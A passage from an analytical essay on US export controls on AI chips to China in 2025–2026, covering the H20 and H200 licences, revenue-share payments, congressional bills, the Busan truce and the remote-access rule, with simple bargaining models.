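BIS can ease a control without publishing a proposal, or simply approve licences, as it did with the H20. It does not have to consult Congress about each change. The law on major arms sales is stricter. Since 1976, the executive branch has had to notify Congress, usually 30 days before approving a sale, which gives Congress time to vote against it, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026).

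Courts provide little restraint either. People normally challenge a federal agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge strike down decisions that are arbitrary or badly explained, but ECRA shields BIS from such challenges. According to Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, a court can still hear a constitutional claim or step in if BIS plainly breaks a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. In two earlier cases, the challengers could not point to such a prohibition. Critics of the H20 release would have the same trouble, because ECRA contains no clear ban on easing a control in exchange for rare earths.

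The law could raise c, the penalty for reversal in the inequality R > D + c, by delaying a reversal, requiring someone else's consent or creating a risk of losing in court. It did hardly any of this for chips, so nearly all of the penalty had to come from politics. In July 2025 the visible political penalty was mostly critical letters and statements from lawmakers.

### A 15 percent share of H20 sales

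The Commerce Department did not immediately issue the licences the government had promised Nvidia in July. On 6 August Huang and Trump agreed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and the department approved the licences two days later, according to the Tax Policy Center. The White House confirmed the government would take the same share from AMD's sales of its MI308 chip, Axios (2025) reported. Trump said he had wanted Huang to "pay us as a country something" in return. That week Bessent called the deal "the model and the beta test" and said he could see it in other industries over time, according to Reason (2025).

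ECRA bars the government from charging a fee in connection with an export licence application. Thea Kendler, a former Commerce Department official, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the authority for the payments was "murky" even if they were side deals outside the licensing process.

The Constitution's Export Clause also forbids taxes and duties on goods exported from any American state. The Supreme Court allows a "user fee", which pays for a government service, such as docking at a government port. A law professor told Fortune (2025) that he could not see how the chip payments would qualify. A percentage of revenue is unrelated to BIS's cost of reviewing an application. The government has a better argument that the clause does not apply, because H20s travel from Taiwan to China without leaving an American state. Dong notes that some cases suggest the clause covers only goods shipped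 from American soil, but that the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

The sums were small for a government. Nvidia had expected the ban to cost it about $8 billion in H20 sales in a quarter, and 15 percent of that is $1.2 billion, roughly a tenth of one percent of federal revenue. According to Fortune, the arrangement was still theoretical in mid-August, and the Commerce Department was working out the legal details.

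The payment probably did not determine whether China would get the H20, because officials had announced the release three weeks before Trump and Huang agreed on the 15 percent. It may have determined when the licences were issued. Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, objected with later cases in mind. He warned that the deal would give the government an incentive to license technology that improved China's AI. In the earlier terms, suppose denying a chip is worth 4 to the president and China offers relief worth 3, so he keeps the control. If the seller then offers a payment he values at 2, the two offers total 5 and he lifts the control, although the chip is no less useful to China's military and China has offered nothing more.

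### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200 to approved customers in China if the United States received 25 percent, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 and about the same processing power, which is nearly seven times that of the H20. Until then, BIS's default had been to refuse licences for such chips.

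The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review but kept the licence requirement. The bureau issued the rule without public comment, and it took effect on the day of publication, 15 January. To qualify, a chip had to be on sale in the United States already, and the exporter had to meet several conditions.

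| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Performance | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second |
| American supply | No delay to American orders, and no diversion of factory capacity that would serve them |
| Volume | Processing power sent to China and Macau at most half of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States, counted separately for each product |
| Users | No military, intelligence or weapons use, including through remote access |
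| Customer's procedures | Physical security, customer screening, and a list of remote users in China and several other countries |
| Testing | An independent American laboratory tests samples from every shipment, in the United States |

The volume limit is looser than it sounds because it is based on the exporter's total US sales since the product's launch, which can only rise. Khawam estimates that China could buy nearly 900,000 H200 equivalents, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. That equals the processing power of about 6 million H20s, compared with the one million that had worried analysts in the summer of 2025.

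The conditions on users are also hard to check because the exporter collects much of the information from the customer, and chips can move once they are inside China. According to Khawam, Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, saw "significant verification challenges". Khawam adds that the Defense Department lists Tencent, a likely buyer, as a Chinese military company. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reported that House lawmakers also worried about strict enforcement. Lutnick responded that Nvidia "must live with" the detailed licence terms.

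Even when an exporter meets every condition, BIS can still refuse a licence after reviewing the application. BIS may also withdraw its approval of a testing laboratory at any time and for any reason, which suspends the easier review for that laboratory's clients until they find another. The rule therefore gives officials several ways to slow sales without announcing a change of policy. But it is hard to explain as an attempt to deny Chinese companies chips, because a Chinese company can seek case-by-case review for H200s in China, while BIS still refuses by default to license them for the same company's data centres in most other countries.

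### How an import tariff collects money on an export

The easier review applies only to chips exported from the United States. Nvidia's H200s are made in Taiwan, so to qualify they have to enter the United States, undergo testing and leave again. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of these chips, effective the same day as the BIS rule. He exempted chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products and public bodies, and for any other use the commerce secretary judges helpful to the American supply chain. The tariff therefore falls mainly on chips bound for China.

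Trump imposed the tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls this use of Section 232 debatable. The investigation behind the tariff found that the United States relied too much on foreign chips, and taxing chips that stop there briefly on their way to China arguably does little to reduce that reliance. The administration's defenders can reply that Nvidia could avoid the tariff by making the chips in America, that the tariff might still apply to some chips for domestic use, and that courts have traditionally deferred to presidents on tariffs.

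Sending the chips through the United States eased one legal problem for the government and worsened another. The payment now looks like a customs duty, so officials can argue that it isn't a fee "in connection with" a licence, a phrase no court appears to have interpreted. But the chips now leave from American soil, which removes the H20 arrangement's best defence against an Export Clause challenge. Dong, who works for a legal advocacy group and wants companies and states to sue, considers both arrangements illegal. The Congressional Research Service reaches no firm conclusion. The fee argument seems strong to me only where officials tie payment to the licence, as Trump did in his own statements.

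A lawsuit also needs a willing plaintiff. Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue, because the government could respond to a defeat by refusing the licences. In January 2026 two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware over the arrangement, but they asked only for access to company records. Dong suggests other plaintiffs, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, and American buyers whose orders might arrive late. Even if one of them won, the court would be ruling only on the charge, and the administration could still license the H200 for free or in exchange for a concession from Beijing.

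It is unclear whether the government collected any money under either arrangement. Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), so the tariff had little to apply to.

### Bills to tie the executive's hands

Lawmakers from both parties proposed bills to limit chip sales by statute, but the bills differ greatly in how firmly they would bind a president.

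| Bill | Main mechanism | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China | Passed the Senate in October 2025, but left out of the final defence bill |
| SAFE Chips Act | No licences for chips stronger than those China may already buy, for 30 months | Not enacted |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | A ban on the strongest chips, and notice to Congress before licences for others | In the defence package, awaiting release |
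| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips | In the defence package, awaiting release |
| MATCH Act | Limits on selling and servicing foreign chipmaking machines in China | In the defence package, awaiting release |

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, filed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to the Congressional Record (2025). The Senate passed the bill with the amendment by 77 to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Congress dropped the amendment from the final version after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. The amendment would have been a weak barrier to trading chips away, because a chip that American customers no longer wanted could still go to China. Banks's office says the January rule adopted the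 bill's core principles, and the rule's conditions on American supply resemble them. But BIS wrote those conditions into its own rule and can remove them just as quickly.

The SAFE Chips Act was more direct. Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons introduced it on 4 December 2025, four days before Trump announced the H200 decision. It would have blocked that decision by keeping the existing limits in place for 30 months. After that, the Commerce Department would have had to brief Congress a month before easing them.

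Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded to the H200 decision by introducing the AI OVERWATCH Act later that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). His committee approved it 42 to 2 in January. Sacks endorsed a social media post that called the bill an attack on presidential authority.

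The bill treats the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips differently. For chips like the H200, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a licence, and Congress could pass a resolution to block it. The president could veto the resolution, so opponents would in practice need a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Khawam reports that members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales, and none has stopped a sale. The arms sales process has worked mainly through informal talks beforehand, which depend on an administration's willingness to listen.

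The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), in the version Banks introduced in April, would have covered the H20. It applies to chips with memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more, and the H20, which fell below the 2023 thresholds, has about 4,000. The bill also extends the waiting period to 60 days for notices sent between 10 July and 7 September. If the department had notified Congress on 14 July 2025, it could not have issued licences before 12 September, five weeks later than it did. The department would also have had to certify that the sales would not harm national security and hand over its analysis, at a time when senior officials were giving conflicting reasons for the release. These requirements add something to c, mostly through delay and embarrassment.

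The bill would leave the executive no discretion over the strongest chips. The department would have to refuse every licence for a chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, with no waiver for emergencies. It would also have to refuse licences for any data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that reaches the 2023 thresholds, which would stop Nvidia from designing another product to fit just under a newer, higher limit.

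In July 2026 Senate leaders added the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts to their defence bill (Rocco, *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*). Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three bills needed to join the final package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and a president who opposed the chip provisions would have to veto the whole bill to stop them.

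At a hearing that day, Scott said of the door to China for advanced chips, "The key must be thrown away" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The package would bar Blackwell-class chips for only 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the ban as an endorsement of Trump's existing policy, which makes it easier for him to accept, but the ban would still take away his option of offering Blackwell chips to Beijing.

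The Chip Security Act would not bind the executive in this way. Its tracking requirement would help catch smugglers, but it would not affect sales the government has approved.

### Does a statute remove too much flexibility?

In a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, Kessler, the bureau's head, defended the H200 rule by arguing that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". That is sound as a general point, because a statutory ban would cost American companies sales and deny China little if Chinese factories could supply plenty of chips as good as the H200. Congress can also be slow to correct itself. In a 1998 defence law, it moved commercial satellites to the stricter controls that apply to weapons, partly out of concern about China. It did not let the president move them back until January 2013, and even then kept the ban on sending them to China.

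Khawam therefore prefers notice and review to an outright ban, even for the strongest chips. Review can adapt to new circumstances, and an administration can quietly withdraw a proposal when it learns that Congress objects. But he concedes that review works only if the executive accepts oversight. In February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion of arms sales to Israel despite a congressional committee's hold.

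A law can limit officials' power to ease a control without limiting their power to tighten it. BIS needed to act quickly in 2023 because Nvidia had found a way around the first chip limits, and a freeze on easing like the one in the SAFE Chips Act would not have prevented that. The Senate's AI OVERWATCH text is clumsier because it fixes its own thresholds until at least 24 months after the administration sends Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. A new data-centre chip with a TPP of 5,000 would automatically be refused a licence, while the H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, could still get one. The rule against new chips has a sensible purpose, but officials could not quickly fix results like this one.

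An expiry date keeps an outdated ban from staying in force, but it also means Beijing knows how long to wait. If the 18 months start when the bill is signed in late December 2026, the ban ends around June 2028, about seven months before Trump's term does. Blackwell chips will be more than three years old by then, so selling them would give away less than it would today.

If China cut off rare earths again, a statute would also prevent Washington from offering Blackwell chips to end the shortage, even if officials thought the exchange worthwhile. The law might deter such a cut-off, because Beijing would know that the chips were unavailable. But the president could still offer lower tariffs or lift other export controls, so Beijing might cut off the minerals anyway and ask for those concessions instead.

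## Did the autumn 2025 truce put chip controls on the table for good?

The chip provisions in the pending defence bill would prevent a president from striking some bargains. No such law applied in the autumn of 2025, when the United States and China imposed and then eased restrictions for a second time. In the truce that followed, the United States agreed to suspend a control that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had called necessary for national security a month earlier, but it kept its best chips and chipmaking tools out of the deal.

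### The affiliates rule

Until September 2025, the Entity List's licence requirement covered a listed company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, unless BIS listed those too. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary and buy through it, and BIS had to keep adding such subsidiaries to the list.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) extended restrictions on 29 September to every foreign company in which listed companies held at least half the shares. The bureau borrowed this test from the Treasury Department's financial sanctions. The rule adds listed owners' holdings together, so it covers a company with one listed owner at 30 percent and another at 25 percent. It also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns 60 percent of firm A, and A owns half of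 firm B, the rule covers B, although the listed company's economic stake in B is only 30 percent. Exporters had to find out who owned their customers and could face penalties for an honest mistake.

By the tests set out earlier, this looks like a denial control. BIS attached no demand to it and wrote that national security required this rule or a stricter one. The evasion it addressed was an old problem. Officials also seem to have drafted the rule well before the autumn. Its docket number begins with 250509, and the numbers on four other recent BIS rules begin with a date within two weeks of publication. If 250509 is also a date, the rule was in preparation by 9 May 2025, three days before the two governments published the Geneva truce. Officials may have held it back for the sake of the talks, though the rule gives no reason for the delay.

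Beijing could still see new export controls as a broken promise. CSIS reports that in June the United States committed, at least implicitly, not to impose new export controls on China.

### How China copied the American rules

China responded ten days later, on 9 October, with six sets of export rules. They covered rare earths, magnet materials, lithium battery inputs and superhard materials, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits “Pause” on Rare-Earth Export Controls*. The law firm Jones Day (2025) described them as China's first attempt to control rare earth goods made in other countries. To do this, Beijing used three legal mechanisms that exporters already knew from American law.

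| Device | American version | China's version of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign direct product | Covers chips made abroad with American technology | Covers listed goods made abroad with Chinese rare earth technology |
| Minimum content | Covers foreign goods if controlled American parts exceed a set share of their value, usually 25 percent | Covers listed foreign goods if Chinese rare earths make up 0.1 percent or more of their value |
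| 50 percent ownership | Extends the Entity List to affiliates | Extends China's own lists of restricted companies to affiliates |

The content threshold was far stricter than the usual American one. A listed component worth $10,000 would need Beijing's approval if it contained $10 of the controlled Chinese materials. The April licences had applied to goods leaving China, but under the new rules a factory in Germany could need Chinese permission to sell a part to a customer in Texas. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) noted that Beijing would refuse licences by default for military users and for companies on its control and watch lists.

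The rules also targeted the chip industry, which let China threaten the factories that made the chips it was not allowed to buy. China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* covered goods made abroad from Chinese magnet materials or sputtering targets, the discs of material from which chipmakers deposit thin films. Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements* reported that the ministry would review case by case any sales for 14-nanometre logic chips, memory chips with 256 or more layers, and the equipment to make and test them. BIS had also used a 14-nanometre threshold in its 2022 rule.

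Chinese officials are unlikely to have written all this in ten days. Like BIS, they probably had rules ready and waited for an occasion to issue them. They also left time to bargain by delaying the controls on foreign-made goods until 1 December. That date gave their threat the deadline that Schelling thought a compellent threat needed.

On 10 October President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November, along with export controls on critical software. Later that month, negotiators in Kuala Lumpur worked out the main terms of a truce, and Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

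### What each side suspended at Busan

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) gives the American account of the deal. The table combines it with the notices the two governments published afterwards, including the extensions of November 2026.

| Side | What it suspended | First end date | Extended to |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Affiliates rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
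| US | Measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding | November 2026 | 9 January 2027 |
| US | 24 percentage points of tariffs | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China | The October export rules | 10 November 2026 | January 2027 |
| China | Ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US, and stricter graphite checks | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |
| China | 24 percentage points of tariffs | November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
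| China | Port fees on American-linked ships | November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China | Restrictions on 27 American companies and other organisations | November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |

Some promises were not part of this timetable. The United States cut the tariff it had imposed over fentanyl by 10 percentage points. It also dropped the threatened 100 percent tariff, according to TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025). China agreed to restrict exports of fentanyl ingredients, end its investigations of American chip companies, and buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million in each of the next three years.

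China kept the April licence requirement for seven rare earths. The White House said China would issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, and called this "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". A general licence spares an exporter from applying for each shipment, but the requirement stays in place and officials can withdraw the licence. The law firm Pillsbury found that Beijing had announced no change to the April rules. Beijing also kept its ban on selling dual-use goods to the American armed forces. As at Geneva, the American description of the deal went further than China's own notices.

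Much of what the two sides gave up was new. The affiliates rule had been in force for six weeks, and China's controls on foreign-made goods had not yet started. The main exception was the mineral ban, which dated from December 2024.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) brings the restrictions back on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acts again. This solves part of the assurance problem from the first section, since each side can resume the pressure if the other stops complying. It also means that the truce lapses automatically, and each expiry date gives both governments a reason to ask for more.

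In September, BIS declared the old ownership test insufficient to protect national security. It restored that test in November without arguing that the danger had shrunk, saying only that it would continue to evaluate the matter. BIS estimated in the suspension notice that companies would file 245 fewer licence applications over the year, but that figure leaves out exporters who would have dropped a customer without applying. Like the H20 ban, the affiliates rule began as a security measure and became a concession, and this time the White House listed the concession publicly.

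### The chips and tools that stayed off the table

The affiliates rule is the only export control in the White House's list of American actions. The chip limits of 2022 and 2023 stayed in force, as did the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which covers high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools. Before meeting Xi, Trump had suggested he might discuss Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, with him. Afterwards he said they had not discussed it.

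Washington appears willing to trade some of its chip controls but not the core denial controls. The suspension of Beijing's mineral ban is good evidence of this. Beijing had imposed the ban in retaliation for the December 2024 controls, and suspended it even though Washington kept all of them.

A government rarely trades away its most valuable asset when a less valuable one will do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the affiliates rule is worth 2 to Washington, the ban on Blackwell sales is worth 8, relief from Beijing's October rules is worth 10, and Washington loses nothing else by reversing either control. If Beijing accepts the affiliates rule, the Blackwell ban survives, even though Washington would have traded it for that relief if Beijing had insisted. An outside observer would see the same deal if the Blackwell ban were worth 80 and Washington would have refused to trade it. Busan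 therefore shows which controls Washington gave up first, but it is little evidence of what Washington would accept in exchange for the rest.

Washington also could not trade away all of the core controls on its own. The Dutch government has its own controls on ASML's lithography machines, so a US president who wanted to offer Beijing access to those machines would have needed The Hague to agree.

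The boundary of the core moved less than six weeks after Busan, when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China without any visible Chinese offer. Washington seems to hold back whichever chips are newest, which is a weaker commitment than a fixed limit because every chip eventually stops being the newest.

The core controls also did not keep China away from the newest chips. Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia's best chips by the hour in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*), so Chinese engineers could use Blackwell over the internet even though it was not up for negotiation in Busan.

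### A pause in new controls

BIS fixed gaps in the chip limits in 2023, but it did very little such work for most of a year during the truce. If the core controls were firm, it should have been able to keep fixing them. CSIS found in 2026 that every American export control action that might seem to affect China had "effectively been paused" since Busan, because the controls had become part of the negotiations.

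Guidance that BIS issued on 31 May 2026 was a partial exception. After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, some exporters wondered whether they could supply Chinese companies outside China without a licence. BIS told them in the guidance that they could not. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explained that the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China was older than the diffusion rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule left it intact. The guidance closed a gap in practice, but BIS could present it as a reading of existing law rather than a new control.

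Trump later gave some support to the idea of a pause. The Singapore company Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, and investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip sales to the company. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. The two departments running the criminal case pointed out that the Commerce Department had opened its investigation in 2024. Trump was guessing at a colleague's motives, but his remark shows that he found such a motive reasonable.

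The earlier inequality concerned lifting a control. A similar one describes the decision to add one. Let D be the value of the new denial, R the harm that a Chinese mineral cut-off would do, and r the chance that Beijing responds with one. Washington gains from the new control only if

D > r × R.

With D at 6 and R at 10, the control is worth having as long as r is below 60 percent. For years American officials could treat r as close to zero. After China responded to the affiliates rule, they had to assume a higher r, so a control that was worth imposing in 2023 might no longer be, even if its security value had not changed.

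In September 2026 the two governments agreed to extend the truce past its first expiry date to 10 January 2027, according to Ma (2026), *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. On 9 November the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the suspension of the affiliates rule to the same date (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026), and Beijing renewed several of its own suspensions that day. China's October rules also stay suspended until January, according to Global Trade Alert's *Temporary suspension of additional export controls for rare earth-related technologies*. By then the affiliates rule will have been suspended for 14 months, after six weeks in force.

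### November 2026: renting chips abroad

One week after extending that suspension, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the most important new chip control since Busan, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Export controls apply to goods and technology that change hands, but a Chinese company that rents computing power abroad never takes possession of a chip. BIS therefore now requires a licence from anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips if they know that the data centre housing the chips will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries.

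Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP, the measure behind the 2023 chip limits, of 12 million. In H200s, that is roughly

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Operators cannot avoid the rule by dividing the chips between buildings, because linked data centres count as one. The rule also covers an operator that bought its chips for other customers and later switches to Chinese customers. It has no minimum content threshold, so it is stricter in that respect than the Chinese rules of October 2025.

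Other provisions are milder. BIS will consider applications case by case, with no presumption of refusal. It has exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which use many chips. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if exporters report the sales. BIS formally repealed the diffusion rule in the same document, 18 months after it stopped enforcing the rule.

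BIS called the restriction on data centres a "logical extension" of existing controls, which is fair, since Chinese companies already needed a licence to own the same chips anywhere in the world. The change is still substantial, given that the Institute for Progress had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

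American politics strongly influenced the timing. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described the rule as the first policy response to that scandal. The Republicans had also just lost ground in the midterm elections, which strengthened calls for a harder line on China.

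The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Because the Treasury secretary leads the trade talks, nobody could pass this rule off as the work of an agency acting alone, unlike the May 2025 warning about Huawei's chips.

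### Beijing protests and then extends

China objected the day after the rule's release. The commerce ministry said the restrictions departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the restrictions economic coercion and said they ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to state news agency Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

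The White House's account of the Busan truce contains no promise to stop issuing export controls. Washington may have made one privately, as CSIS believes it did implicitly in June 2025. If it did not, Beijing is reading such a promise into the spirit of the truce, much as it did after Geneva.

A week later China had an easy way to retaliate. Its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony would end on 27 November, and it only had to let the date pass. Instead, the commerce ministry announced on 24 November that the suspension would continue until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). (The Straits Times wrote that this brought the minerals into line with the rest of the truce, but the ministry's date is 17 days later.)

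One reading is that Washington can still tighten its controls. It closed off a major source of computing power days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, yet the meeting went ahead and the minerals kept their exemption. In 2025, by contrast, China answered the affiliates rule in ten days with controls that applied worldwide. On this view, Beijing registers its objections but values the truce too much to end it. Xi also has domestic reasons to want calm, with a party leadership congress due in 2027.

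The other reading is that every new control now counts as a breach, and Beijing has only postponed its response. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and still had many options. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but retained "a re-escalation switch" in case the next American step went further. Under this reading, the year-long pause is normal, and it took a scandal and an election defeat to interrupt it.

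The mineral extension is weaker evidence for the first reading than it appears. The two governments had already agreed in September to carry the wider truce into January, and Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought China had probably planned the extension before the turmoil at Nvidia ended. Beijing may also expect lenient licensing, which would give it little reason to retaliate against the rule as written. Trump had lobbied Nvidia to bring Huang back, and Wilder said this showed the Chinese that the president believes in selling them technology, whatever other officials want.

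Still, the second reading cannot easily explain why Washington acted at all. If officials had thought retaliation nearly certain, they could have answered the scandal by restricting Megaspeed alone. The truce seems to have made new controls riskier without ruling them out, and the risk depends on what Beijing expects to happen next. Each control that Beijing does not answer with a cut-off lowers r, the chance of retaliation officials must consider, and one severe response would raise it again.

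China can also ask for generous licensing in return for renewing the truce. Both governments must decide on renewal by 10 January, and the mineral suspension ends on 27 January, but data centres have until 17 February to obtain their licences. BIS could grant China's request without changing the rule. If BIS refuses most of the applications and China keeps supplying the minerals, Washington will have shown that it can repair its chip controls during a truce. If BIS approves most of them soon after a renewal, the remote-access rule will have become another bargaining chip.

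## Did China rely on the chips once they were offered again?

American officials who defended the H20's release argued that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, or "addicted", as Lutnick put it. That could work only if Chinese buyers accepted the dependence. They had reason to hesitate, because Washington had banned the same chip three months earlier.

### What is an unreliable supply worth?

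A buyer who expects a possible cut-off will value a supplier less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese company gains 10 from building its AI on Nvidia's chips if the supply lasts. If Washington cuts the supply, the company loses 5, because it has to rewrite its software in a hurry and buy whatever chips it can find. Chinese chips are worse but safe, and are worth 6 to the company. If p is the chance that the supply lasts, relying on Nvidia is the better choice only if

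10p − 5(1 − p) > 6,

so p has to exceed 11/15, or about 73 percent. That is a demanding standard. With a 10 percent chance of a cut-off each year, the chance of getting through three years without one is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent, and the company should already prefer Chinese chips.

Companies can also buy Nvidia's chips now while preparing a substitute. Suppose keeping a Chinese alternative ready costs 2, so the company gets 8 if the supply lasts and 4 if it does not.

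| Chance that supply lasts | Rely on Nvidia | Buy Nvidia and prepare a substitute | Use Chinese chips only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.5 | 7.6 | 6 |
| 60% | 4 | 6.4 | 6 |
| 40% | 1 | 5.6 | 6 |

Preparing a substitute is the best choice when a company's trust, p, is between 50 and about 82 percent. If its trust falls from 90 to 60 percent, the company keeps buying from Nvidia but also starts paying to prepare a substitute. Nvidia's sales would stay the same, at least until the substitute was ready.

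The Chinese government has another reason to prefer Chinese chips, because each order with Huawei helps pay for Huawei's next chip, which benefits other Chinese buyers. The company placing the order considers only its own gain, so officials may want to block purchases of US chips even when companies are keen to make them.

### Beijing discourages the H20

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced the H20's return, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20 that might let outsiders track the chip or shut it down. Nvidia denied that its chips have any.

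The agency cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and the Chip Security Act would require exporters to monitor where their chips are. Chips that a foreign government could switch off would be far riskier to depend on, because that government could disable the chips a company already owned as well as stop new deliveries. The American proposal to catch smugglers therefore gave Beijing a reason, or at least a pretext, to refuse legal chips.

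In August, according to press reports, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and asked some why they could not use Chinese chips. The reports linked this guidance partly to anger at Lutnick's remark. That anger cannot fully explain the guidance, because Beijing had begun to favour Chinese chips earlier. China's economic planning agency issued energy-efficiency rules in 2024, before Washington banned the H20. Rhodium Group points out that these rules technically barred data centres from installing the chip, whether or not officials enforced them.

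Nvidia ordered 300,000 H20s from its manufacturer, TSMC, at the end of July, according to Wu's *H20 Back in the Chinese Market*. But the company told investors in early 2026 that it had earned only about $60 million from the H20 under the licences Washington granted in August. Even at an implausibly low $6,000 a chip, that is at most 10,000 chips, or about 3 percent of the order. Rhodium Group had expected Nvidia to find buyers easily in the near term. It was probably right that Chinese companies wanted the chips, but it had also questioned whether Beijing would let them decide.

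Beijing then turned against a chip that was weak enough to need no American licence. When Nvidia announced the H20's return, it also announced a new graphics card for China, the RTX Pro, which it promoted for smart factories and logistics. In mid-September the Cyberspace Administration reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing one version, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel their orders. Chinese officials may have feared that Washington would eventually ban it too, or thought that Chinese chips could replace it.

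The same week, China's competition regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions of its purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli networking company. The regulator objected to the weakened products that Nvidia had sold in China to comply with American export controls, according to Game Industry Library (2026), which summarises Nvidia's annual filing. The finding may also have been a bargaining move, since American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in Madrid at the time. The White House said after Busan that China would end its investigations of American chip companies, but Nvidia still listed the case as a risk in February 2026.

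### The H200 and Beijing's quota

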